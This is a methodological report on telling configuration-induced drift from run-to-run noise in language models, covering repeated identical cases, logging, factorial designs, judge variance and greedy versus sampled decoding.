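# Telling configuration-induced drift from run-to-run noise in language models by repeating identical cases

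## Drift, noise and why one run of each configuration cannot separate them

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and software around it picks continuations one after another until the answer is complete. People who run such models often change the model version, the standing instructions that precede every request (the system prompt), the numerical precision of the model's weights, or the server. Each time, they want to know whether the model now behaves differently. The natural check is to send one request before the change, send it again afterward, and compare the answers. But a language model can answer the same request differently even when nothing has changed, so a different answer is weak evidence that the change had an effect. Repeating identical requests under each configuration can provide better evidence.

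A *case* is an input that stays byte-for-byte identical in every run. A *configuration* is everything someone can set other than the case: model version, system prompt, decoding settings, weight precision, serving software, and any tools the model can call. A *repeat* is another run of the same case under the same configuration.

### Where the variation comes from

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new scores from the longer text. Under *sampled decoding*, the software picks the token at random according to those probabilities. It usually divides the logits by a setting called temperature before converting them. Suppose a refusal and a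 compliant answer begin with two different tokens, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same logits give about 0.84 and 0.16. *Greedy decoding*, which most interfaces label temperature 0, always takes the most probable token, so this model would refuse every time. Each pick affects all the later ones, so a single different token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

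Random sampling is the first source of noise and usually the largest. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models and counted the distinct answers. At temperature 0.7, the count was almost 99% of the number of runs for both models, so nearly every run produced new wording. At temperature 0, it fell to 24% for the model behind a commercial interface and 9% for the one on a local machine, which is still more than one distinct answer per prompt on average.

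The variation that remains at temperature 0 has two other sources. One is numerical error, since the same model can compute slightly different scores for the same text each time, so even greedy decoding is not exactly repeatable. The other is change in the serving environment, including restarts, how the provider handles load, and, for a model that acts on websites, changes to the websites. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), web agents ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, but rerunning the same condition still changed the outcome of 12.1 to 14.3% of tasks in three experimental arms. Sampling cannot explain these changes, and the sites accumulated state between runs instead of resetting.

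Users of hosted models cannot always turn sampling off. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) sent byte-identical requests to fourteen commercial deployments, and eight rejected temperature 0 and ran at their default setting.

### A refusal with probability 0.7

It therefore makes sense to treat a model as a source of probabilities. Let $p(i,c)$ be the probability that a behaviour, such as refusal, occurs on case $i$ under configuration $c$. *Drift* is a change in the probability distribution of the model's behaviour on a case, caused by a change of configuration. For a yes-or-no behaviour, it is a change in $p$. *Noise* is the difference between runs of the same case under the same configuration. It appears as the scatter of single runs around $p$, since each run records either a refusal or no refusal, even when $p$ is 0.7.

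Not all papers use these terms this way. Nicholson uses "baseline behavioural drift" for variation between identical runs, which this report calls noise, and other work on agents also calls such variation drift.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) describe a model as a mapping from an input to a distribution over outputs. Their hypothesis of no effect is that two such distributions are equal. Running each configuration once gives one draw from each distribution, and the two draws may differ even when the distributions are the same.

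How often? Take a model that refuses a certain request with probability 0.7 under the old configuration and 0.7 under the new one. There is no drift. The two single runs disagree if the first is a refusal and the second is not, with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or the other way round, with probability 0.3 × 0.7. Together that is

$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42.$$

Someone who reads any difference as an effect of the change will be wrong 42% of the time on this case.

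The opposite error is as easy to make. If the old probability is $p$ and the new one $q$, two single runs differ with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Some illustrative values:

| Old probability of refusal | New probability of refusal | Drift | Chance that two single runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | none | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.50 |
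| 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.50 |

The move from 0.9 to 0.7 triples the rate at which the request gets past the refusal, from 10% to 30%. Yet two single runs agree 66% of the time, and they disagree *less* often than they do for the model that stayed at 0.7. When the old probability is exactly 0.5, the chance of disagreement is one half whatever the new probability is, so comparing the two runs gives no information about drift. Even for the large fall from 0.7 to 0.4, someone who initially thought that fall and no drift equally likely should raise their probability of drift only from 50% to about 56% after seeing the two runs differ.

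Most cases are not like this. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed when only the seed changed was 5.1% at temperature 0, 12.7% at 0.3, 17.2% at 0.7 and 23.6% at 1.0. Inconsistent labelling accounts for a little of this. Even at temperature 1, about three quarters of the prompts got the same label with all five seeds. A single run of this model matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

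Single runs are perhaps enough for a rough estimate of how often a model refuses. Comparing configurations is harder, because drift may affect only a few cases in a hundred, and a single-run error rate near 10% at temperature 1 is enough to hide it. The borderline cases that vary between runs are also the most likely to change when somebody edits a system prompt, so drift and noise tend to affect the same cases.

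Combining single-run results into a total score reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions, which an automatic judge scored against 149 criteria. The agent passed between 105 and 123 criteria per run, and the recorded decision changed on 15 to 28 criteria between consecutive runs. An automatic optimisation procedure later kept a modification to the agent because the score rose by seven criteria on a single run. The unmodified agent's score had also differed by seven criteria between its sixth and seventh runs, from 116 to 109.

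### What a single run adds together

A model from classical statistics shows what goes wrong and which remedy fits which part of it. Write the outcome of one run as a sum:

$$Y_{icwr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + (\alpha\beta)_{ic} + \gamma_w + \varepsilon_{icwr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The case term $\alpha_i$ is how far case $i$ lies above or below it: some requests draw more refusals than others under any configuration. The configuration term $\beta_c$ is a shift that configuration $c$ gives to all cases alike. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{ic}$ is whatever that configuration does to case $i$ beyond the common shift. The term $\gamma_w$ belongs to the *window*, a block of runs made close together in time on the same service, or to the *server instance*, one start of the serving software. Last comes $\varepsilon_{icwr}$, the accident of repeat $r$, which for a sampled model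 is mostly the random draw of tokens. (The sum is a simplification. A restart may disturb some cases and leave others alone, and a fuller model would let $\gamma$ vary by case too.)

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer sum of this kind, with separate terms for prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judging model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the shortest version, in which a score is the question's mean score plus a random part that averages to zero.

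Now run case $i$ once under configuration A and once under B, and subtract. The overall average and the case term cancel, which is the benefit of using the same case on both sides. What is left is

$$(\beta_B - \beta_A) + \left[(\alpha\beta)_{iB} - (\alpha\beta)_{iA}\right] + (\gamma_{w'} - \gamma_w) + (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon).$$

The first two differences are drift and the last two are noise, but the experiment produces one number for all four. More cases help to estimate the common shift $\beta_B - \beta_A$, but with one run per cell we still cannot tell a case that really moved from one that happened to come out differently. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) fits a similar model to benchmarks that a language model scores. It uses three runs because a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor", the amount of disagreement between runs of identical configurations.

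Extra repeats average out only $\varepsilon$, and the variance of its mean is inversely proportional to the number of repeats. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise, unless the lower temperature is itself being studied, because it changes the model's behaviour as well as the scatter. For example, the model that refused with probability 0.7 becomes one that always refuses.

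Repeating a case within one window does not average out the window term, because all the repeats share it. More repeats make the estimate more precise but leave this error in place. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) reports an experiment that gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months in 2025. The averages of each group of ten showed no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of their variance and swung the score by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cause is uncertain, though Tschisgale and Wulff suspect the way providers handle busy hours, and the experiment covered only one problem on one model. Still, a team that tested its old prompt at one point in that cycle and its new prompt at another could have mistaken an effect of timing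 for an effect of the prompt.

Suzuki's deployments show the same thing in labels. Each received 70 prompts five times on each of two days. Gemini 3.8 Flash looked perfectly stable within each day, giving every prompt the same label in all five runs through both of its routes. But the label changed the next day for one prompt through one route and two prompts through the other.

Self-hosted servers have the same problem, with the instance in place of the window. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found that one instance of vLLM, a widely used serving program, reproduced its outputs bit for bit, but a fresh instance with identical settings differed by up to 0.94 in a logit. A shift of that size in the logit of one of two options changes the odds between them by a factor of about two and a half. Repeats on the first instance alone would have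 given a noise estimate of exactly zero. A comparison of two weight formats always involves two instances, so its result includes $\gamma_{w'} - \gamma_w$.

Running both configurations in the same windows, or over several restarts of each, makes the window term cancel or average out. A comparison across time on a hosted model is harder to fix because, as Joshi (2026) argues in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, the model's public name refers to a service rather than an artefact. Joshi scored one hosted model's beliefs about a hidden piece in a chess variant. Switching to a rebuilt test set-up on the same day moved the score by 0.0429, with a 95% interval from 0.0182 to 0.0667. The estimated effect of the passage of time was −0.0166, with an interval from −0.0483 to 0.0157. That interval includes zero, so the data cannot show whether the service changed in between.

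### Three questions that need different designs

"Did the change do anything?" can mean at least three things, and the terms of the sum play different parts in each.

*Did this case change?* Answering this means comparing $p(i,A)$ with $p(i,B)$ for a single $i$, such as a request that a company must always refuse. Only runs of that case, in more than one window, can help, because even five hundred other prompts provide no direct evidence about it.

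If the question is whether behaviour changed on these particular cases, the set is fixed, as when an operator keeps a list of requests that customers really send. Each case can have few repeats, because noise averages out across cases as well as within them, and the list need not represent any wider set of cases. The answer does depend on what counts as a change. If ten cases rise by 0.3 and ten fall by 0.3, the average drift is zero even though every case has drifted. A test of the average will miss this, but a test built on the interaction term can detect it.

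*Would behaviour on similar cases change?* Answering this means treating the cases as a sample from a larger population, which makes the interaction a source of error, because another sample might have contained more of the cases that rise. Repeats cannot reduce this error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with two models and 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets 50 right and the other 52, and both answer so consistently that a rerun would change nothing. The second model is still not reliably better, because a different hundred questions could easily reverse the order.

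*New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, gives the last two questions separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

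How much repeats can help with the third question depends on how much of the variance lies between cases and how much between repeats of the same case. On a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations, the share of single-run variance that lies between problems, of 0.59 to 0.95. Endless repetition would remove at most a twentieth of the variance of the average score at 0.95, but about two fifths at 0.59, a reduction that may well justify the extra runs.

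Wang regards the fixed-set question as the wrong one for most benchmarks, since people usually care about the ability behind the questions. That reasoning is fair for ranking models, but it is less persuasive for an operator who is about to change a server and has a list of requests whose results must not change. The fixed-set question is the right one for that operator, and it takes much less work to answer because the list does not have to represent anything beyond itself.

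## Fixing the cases, the configurations and the outcome to be measured

That operator's list stays fixed only if the model receives the same bytes on every run, and saving the prompts in a file does not guarantee this. Client libraries add default parameters, templates wrap the text in role markers, and some test programs insert today's date or list the available tools in a varying order. Any of these can make a repeat slightly different from the original case.

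### Logging each request and reply

The remedy is to capture the request as it leaves the program and store its hash, a short string that changes if any byte of the request changes. It helps to hash the case separately from the rest of the request, because the case hash must match in every run under both configurations, while the hash of the rest should take exactly one value per configuration. The check itself is also worth testing, to confirm that it can fail. Joshi's chess experiment included a rules document in the prompt. Joshi recomputed the document's hash when the program read it, then deliberately substituted another revision to make sure the check would detect the change.

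Even a complete record of requests does not show what the service did with them. The experiment in *Ask Which, Not How Good* reached its models through a gateway that cached responses. At first, 99.8% of the repeats came back as byte-identical copies, so the estimated noise was zero. The copies were discovered only because the experiment had logged the identifier of every response. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) contains a good record for hosted models. It gives the model name requested, the name returned in each response, the host, the time of the calls and the parameters sent, and it lists the providers' undisclosed decoding defaults as unknown.

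A log for repeated cases needs roughly these fields:

| Field stored for every run | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|
| Hash of the case | An inserted date or altered template in a supposedly fixed input |
| Hash and full text of the rest of the request | A second, unplanned change of configuration |
| Model name requested and model name returned | A name that now leads to another version |
| Response identifier | A cache sending back old replies |
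| Time and server instance | A change of window that coincides with the change of configuration |
| Token count and reason for stopping | Empty or truncated replies |
| Raw reply | An error in parsing or grading, which can then be fixed without new runs |

A logged parameter may have had no effect. The usual example is the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator used for sampling. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most of the providers it used offered no seed parameter, and that a service may accept a seed without guaranteeing identical output. A simple test is to send an open-ended request ten times at temperature 1 with one seed, then ten times with ten different seeds. If the same-seed replies vary as much as the others, the seed has no effect. Temperature can be tested in a similar way, since replies at 0 should vary much less than replies at 1.

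Such tests can miss an incomplete snapshot if they compare restored copies only with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated agent environment and restored five copies of each into identically seeded processes. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when simulated tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded how far the random-number stream had advanced, and restoring that position removed every divergence.

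A wrong setting can also hide an effect. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes a discarded pilot in which a misconfigured decoding parameter added enough noise to mask the whole effect the paper later reported. Nothing in the pilot's output distinguished this from a genuine result.

### One change or a bundle of changes

Comparing two configurations measures the combined effect of everything that differs between them, whatever the experimenter calls the change. In Joshi's same-day control, for example, the model had to state probabilities for where a hidden piece stood. Its score was its mean squared error minus the error of spreading probability evenly over all remaining pieces, so a positive score is worse than an even guess. Each arm played 100 games under the same public model name, with the same opponent and output limit. The older test set-up scored +0.0530 and the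 rebuilt one +0.0101, and the difference is the same-day shift of 0.0429 mentioned earlier.

But the set-ups differed in six ways:

- the interface that carried the requests;
- whether one call asked for both the move and the belief, or two separate calls did;
- how the prompt presented the model's own position;
- the thinking setting (none against medium);
- whether the program passed on sampling parameters;
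- the revision of the rules document.

The revisions of the rules differed only in a version label at the end, so the rules are an unlikely cause. The design gives no way to choose among the other components. The arms also ran one after the other instead of alternating, so a short-lived change in the service could also be the cause.

A factorial design separates components by running combinations of them. Suppose a team has changed both the system prompt and the thinking setting, and the refusal rate on its cases has fallen from 0.70 to 0.38. Running the two missing combinations might give these invented figures:

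| | Old thinking setting | New thinking setting |
|---|---|---|
| Old system prompt | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| New system prompt | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The new prompt alone lowers the rate by 0.10 and the new thinking setting alone by 0.02. Together they lower it by 0.32, so 0.20 of the fall is an interaction that appears only when both changes are present:

$$(0.38 - 0.60) - (0.68 - 0.70) = -0.20.$$

Testing each change separately against the old configuration would have suggested a total fall of 0.12.

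Joshi's main experiment was a two-by-two grid of this kind, crossing two models with two limits on output length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored +0.0242 and +0.0262 at the shorter and longer limits, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored −0.0131 and −0.0104. The gap between the models is almost the same at both limits, so the grid shows no sign of an interaction. No belief reply in the grid reached even the shorter limit, so these results don't show that output limits are irrelevant. The models differ in release and product tier, so the model factor is also a bundle of changes.

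Testing all combinations of six two-way choices would take 64 configurations, but a fractional factorial design needs only eight. Each component has its old setting in four of them and its new setting in the other four, balanced against the other components. With 25 games per configuration, the total is 200 games, the same as in Joshi's control, and each component's effect is still estimated by comparing 100 games with 100. However, eight configurations are too few to separate the effect of one component from certain interactions between two others, whereas 16 are enough. Precision is a harder problem. The 95% interval around Joshi's difference extends about 0.024 on either side, so a single dominant component would probably be detectable, but six equal contributions of 0.007 would not.

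A team that will deploy all its changes together may not need any of this. Comparing the bundles is enough, as long as the team reports the change as a bundle and lists what was in it.

### Choosing the outcome

A reply can enter the analysis as a decision, a graded score, a ranking or a distance between texts, and the choice affects how much noise and drift the experiment finds. A decision, such as refusing or choosing option C, is the easiest to interpret. If the decision on a case differs between two runs or two configurations, the case has *flipped*. A graded score also captures changes of degree, but a person or a program has to assign it. For ranked lists, *When Stability Fails* (2026) compares sets of 20 genes by their Jaccard index, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists that share 18 genes score 18/22, or about 0.82. The index ignores order,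 so it suits a user who will test all 20 genes better than one who will test only the top three.

When we measure the distance between whole texts, almost any difference increases it, including harmless rewording. A distance of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret until we know how far apart two runs of the same configuration usually are.

Exact match is the strictest comparison, and it inflates disagreement as replies get longer. Suppose a model fills in a form with 20 fields, and two runs agree on each field 99% of the time, independently. The whole forms match with probability

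$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

Under exact match, 18% of pairs therefore disagree, although only one field in a hundred differs. Comparing field by field is more useful. The problem is worse in free text, because an early difference changes the text that follows.

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports one rate of total agreement over repeated runs for the raw text and another for the answer extracted from it. Both rates depend on the number of runs, so a ten-run rate is not comparable with a two-run rate. If a case gives its usual answer 95% of the time, ten runs all agree only about 60% of the time, while two runs agree about 90% of the time.

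Outputs can differ in wording but not in meaning. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) ran 500 pairs of questions and texts 50 times each. Outputs varied about 1 to 7% of the time by string comparison, but a language model that compared meanings treated more than 99% as the same. Rigid matching rules can also make the prompt appear to matter more than it does. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), human annotators checked answers to 50 questions per dataset under 12 prompt templates and found that correctness varied little between templates. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe that work as attributing part of the prompt sensitivity that others had reported to rigid answer matching. But a comparison can also be too lenient. If a new configuration drops a safety warning from otherwise identical advice, a grader that checks only the main answer will miss the change.

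Opposite changes cancel out in average accuracy, just as they do in average drift. If 60 of 1,000 cases go from right to wrong and 60 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 12% of the cases have flipped. Quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision, can behave this way. Counting these flips still leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, so it is better to record the answer itself and work out correctness later.

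Replies with no usable answer need their own category. Joshi excluded replies too malformed to score, and under the older set-up only 1,212 of 1,682 were usable. The usable share differed under the rebuilt set-up, so the two averages cover different sets of positions. When such replies are excluded, a configuration could seem to improve by producing unreadable replies to the hardest cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues also record requests that the provider declined separately from replies that the program could not parse.

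All these rules should be written down before the first run, because someone who chooses the outcome after seeing the data can unintentionally choose one that shows drift. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranks eight model variants by how consistently they answer, then audits its own ranking. It finds choices of analysis, specification and instrumentation that could each change the headline result even if the models' outputs stayed the same.

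### When another model does the grading

Many graded scores come from a language model acting as judge, whose verdicts also vary between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models which of two stored answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge 28% of the questions had rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because a tie counted as a third verdict. At temperature 0 the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

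Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but it measures how often a verdict differs from the majority, not how often two runs differ. On a question where 20% of verdicts go against the majority and none are ties, two single verdicts disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The figures also somewhat overstate pure noise, because the experiment randomised which answer came first. The inputs were therefore not byte-identical, and a preference for the first answer would count as inconsistency. Yagubyan also chose closely matched answers as a stress test, so a judge that checks for an obvious refusal should be much more consistent.

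Grading one stored answer several times isolates the judge's noise, because the model under test contributes nothing new. To measure both sources, collect $G$ answers to a case under one configuration and have the judge grade each answer $K$ times. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance between answers and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance between gradings of the same answer. The average of all the scores then has variance

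$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{GK}.$$

The variance of the $K$ scores within each answer estimates $\sigma_j^2$ directly. The variance of the answers' average scores includes both sources and has an expected value of $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_j^2/K$, so subtracting the estimate of $\sigma_j^2/K$ leaves an estimate of $\sigma_a^2$. With few answers, this estimate can be negative. *CyclicJudge* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting negative estimates to zero. A zero estimate means that the variation was too small to detect, though it may still exist.

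*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three answers and graded each three times, with a panel of three judges deciding by majority. The variance between answers was about 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between gradings. If the ratio is two, with $\sigma_a^2 = 2$ for answers and $\sigma_j^2 = 1$ for gradings, the mean of three answers graded three times each has a variance of 2/3 + 1/9, or about 0.78. The mean of nine answers graded once each has a variance of 2/9 + 1/9, or about 0.33. Regrading is useful for measuring the judge, but it is a poor way to reduce noise when new answers are quick to produce. It becomes more worthwhile when an agent takes an hour to produce each answer.

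Having one judge regrade answers cannot show how far that judge differs from others. In *CyclicJudge*, the variance between judges was 0.34 to 0.95 for the five models it scored on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, compared with 0 to 0.27 between generated answers. Using the same judge for both configurations cancels much of the difference between judges, but not any preference the judge has for one configuration's style. The judge's prompt must stay fixed for the same reason. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found swings of 24 percentage points between prompts for the same judge model, and wording alone produced about as much variance as a change of judge. It is sensible to store all the answers, remove their configuration labels, shuffle the answers, and grade them in one session. If the provider later withdraws the judge, its replacement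 can regrade both sets.

Judges tend to agree more when they choose between two answers than when they score each alone, but the order of the answers affects their choice. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If the old configuration's answer always came first, that advantage would look like an effect of the change, so the judge needs to see each pair in both orders.

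### Repeating a case and rewording it

Repeating a case measures how much the outcome varies when the model receives exactly the same text, while rewording it measures how far the result depends on one way of asking. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) gives the two separate variance terms. More repeats average out the random choice of tokens, but only a sample of different wordings gives information about the effect of wording. *When Stability Fails* shows why repeating a case cannot replace rewording it. Two similar prompts about the same gene table each gave very stable lists when repeated, yet for some models the two lists had little in common.

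If each wording is run only once, the estimated effect of wording includes run-to-run noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) acknowledges this by calling its wording component an upper bound. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 20 rewordings of each problem, each answered once at temperature 0. They counted a problem if even one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. On average, 45.9% of problems went from right on the original to wrong on at least one rewording. If wording had no effect and noise independently turned a right answer wrong in 3% of runs, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 runs would be $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. Real noise at temperature 0 is probably smaller and limited to fewer problems, and the models largely agreed on which rewordings did the most damage, which pure noise would not produce. So wording very likely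 matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Running the original wording 20 more times would have provided a baseline for the noise.

Bellibatlu and colleagues build that baseline into every item. Each judge gets wording A twice and wording B twice, and the loss from rewording is the judge's agreement with itself minus its agreement across wordings. Across 25 judges and four tasks, rewording reduced agreement on every task, most of all for ratings from one to five. For a yes-or-no verdict, suppose the judge answers yes with probability $p$ under A and $q$ under B, and the draws are independent. If we average its self-agreement over both wordings, the loss is exactly $(p-q)^2$. A move from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore lowers agreement by only four points, and a judge near 0.5 under one wording can lose at most about 25 points. A very noisy judge can thus look insensitive to wording, which is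 one reason Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results where self-agreement is below 0.90.

Rewordings are useful when the result has to cover similar requests, provided they ask for the same thing. Messing requires variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. The analysis still has to group rewordings of the same request, because they are not independent cases. When the change under test is a new system prompt, its wording is part of the configuration, and the users' requests must stay byte-for-byte identical. Some statistical tests can allow for harmless rewordings of a prompt, but they need repeats of each wording.

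## Choosing greedy or sampled decoding

The experimenter also chooses how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, which is the largest source of noise, but some noise remains. Greedy runs also respond to different kinds of drift than sampled runs do.

### Why greedy runs still differ

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 0.4 to 100, rounds 100.4 to 100, adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds that to 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. A model's logits come from very long sums, so a different order gives slightly different logits.

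It is less obvious why the order of additions would change between two runs of the same request. A common explanation, given by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, work on many parts of a sum at once and combine them in whatever order they finish. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputes this in a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time, and the calculations that produce a model's answer normally contain no additions whose order depends on timing.

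Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, each processor core can add up a whole row of the calculation alone. A small batch has too few rows to keep every core busy, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the partial results. That changes the grouping of the additions, and so the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same simultaneous requests, but one customer cannot control what the others send. The developers of SGLang, another serving program, accept this account in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

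The order of addition can also depend on how the server divides up a single request, for example on whether it processes the whole prompt from scratch or reuses stored results from an earlier run. This may be why Nicholson's local model still averaged two or three distinct answers per prompt at temperature 0. It ran with a batch size of one, so other users' requests could not have affected it.

A tiny change in the logits usually has no visible effect because the top token leads by a wide margin, but it can change the answer when two tokens nearly tie. Yuan and colleagues print the probabilities at a point where two greedy runs of one question chose different tokens and went on to continue different texts. In the first run "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and in the second they had 46.64% and 46.65%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is exactly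 the spacing between neighbouring numbers from 16 to 32 in BF16, the 16-bit format the model was using. One rounding step was therefore probably enough to turn a clear preference into a tie.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size caused the differences, although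 it comes from one prompt on one model. Exact matching would make this system look very unstable, but a check of Feynman's birthplace would find almost no variation, since Queens is part of New York City.

### How much noise is left at temperature 0

Yuan and colleagues ran the same questions with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long chains of reasoning, the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups on 30 competition problems was 9.15 percentage points in the 16-bit format BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. Two models that do not reason at length had standard deviations below two points on the same problems in BF16, probably because shorter answers offer fewer chances for a near-tie between tokens.

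With 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers account for the large figure. On MATH500, a much larger set of problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. More than 90% of its answers still diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32. These figures compare different set-ups, so an operator with one fixed server should see less variation. Customers of a hosted model do not know which hardware will handle their next request, so the figures may be closer to what they see. Operators can switch to FP32 on their own machines, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and running time of BF16.

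A single number for this leftover noise would make services easier to compare. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose one. The background temperature of a service is the temperature at which a perfectly repeatable system would vary as much as the service does at a nominal temperature of 0. Estimating it takes three steps:

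1. Run a stable local model many times on a set of questions at each of a series of temperatures. For every question, record the largest share of identical answers.
2. Run the hosted model many times on the same questions at temperature 0 and record the same share.
3. Find the local temperature whose distribution of shares is closest to the hosted model's.

For GPT-4.1 nano, Messina and Scotta used 200 questions, with 32 local runs per temperature and 100 hosted runs, and cut every answer at 32 tokens. They reported 0.075, the average of the estimates from two local models (0.05 and 0.10). Smaller tests with 30 questions gave 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.

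The figures for the two local models differ by a factor of two, so the number is best treated as a rough guide. The 32-token limit is an even stronger reason for caution. The Feynman answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a test that stopped at 32 would have given that server a background temperature of zero. A zero for short answers therefore does not show that longer ones repeat. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes a warning in documentation from Anthropic, which makes Claude, that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

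### What each mode can detect

Consider a model that decides between refusing and complying with a single token, and refuses with probability $p$ at temperature 1. Dividing both logits by a temperature $T$ raises the odds $p/(1-p)$ to the power $1/T$, so the probability of refusal becomes

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 0.2$ the power is 5. A probability of 0.52 has odds of about 1.083, which become 1.49, and the new probability is 1.49/2.49, or about 0.60. As $T$ approaches 0, anything above one half goes to 1 and anything below it goes to 0, which is greedy decoding. Here is what two changes of configuration look like in each mode:

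| Probability of refusal at temperature 1 | Greedy decoding | Sampled at 1.0 | Sampled at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 before, 0.48 after | Always refuses, then never refuses | Falls 4 points | Falls 20 points, from 0.60 to 0.40 |
| 0.95 before, 0.60 after | Always refuses both times | Falls 35 points | Falls 12 points, from 1.00 to 0.88 |

Greedy decoding shows the small shift as a complete reversal and does not show the large one at all. A user of the sampled model would hardly notice the small shift, but the large one raises the share of compliant answers from 5% to 40%. By the usual standards, confirming the four-point drop would take roughly 2,400 sampled runs of each configuration, while confirming the 35-point drop would take about 20.

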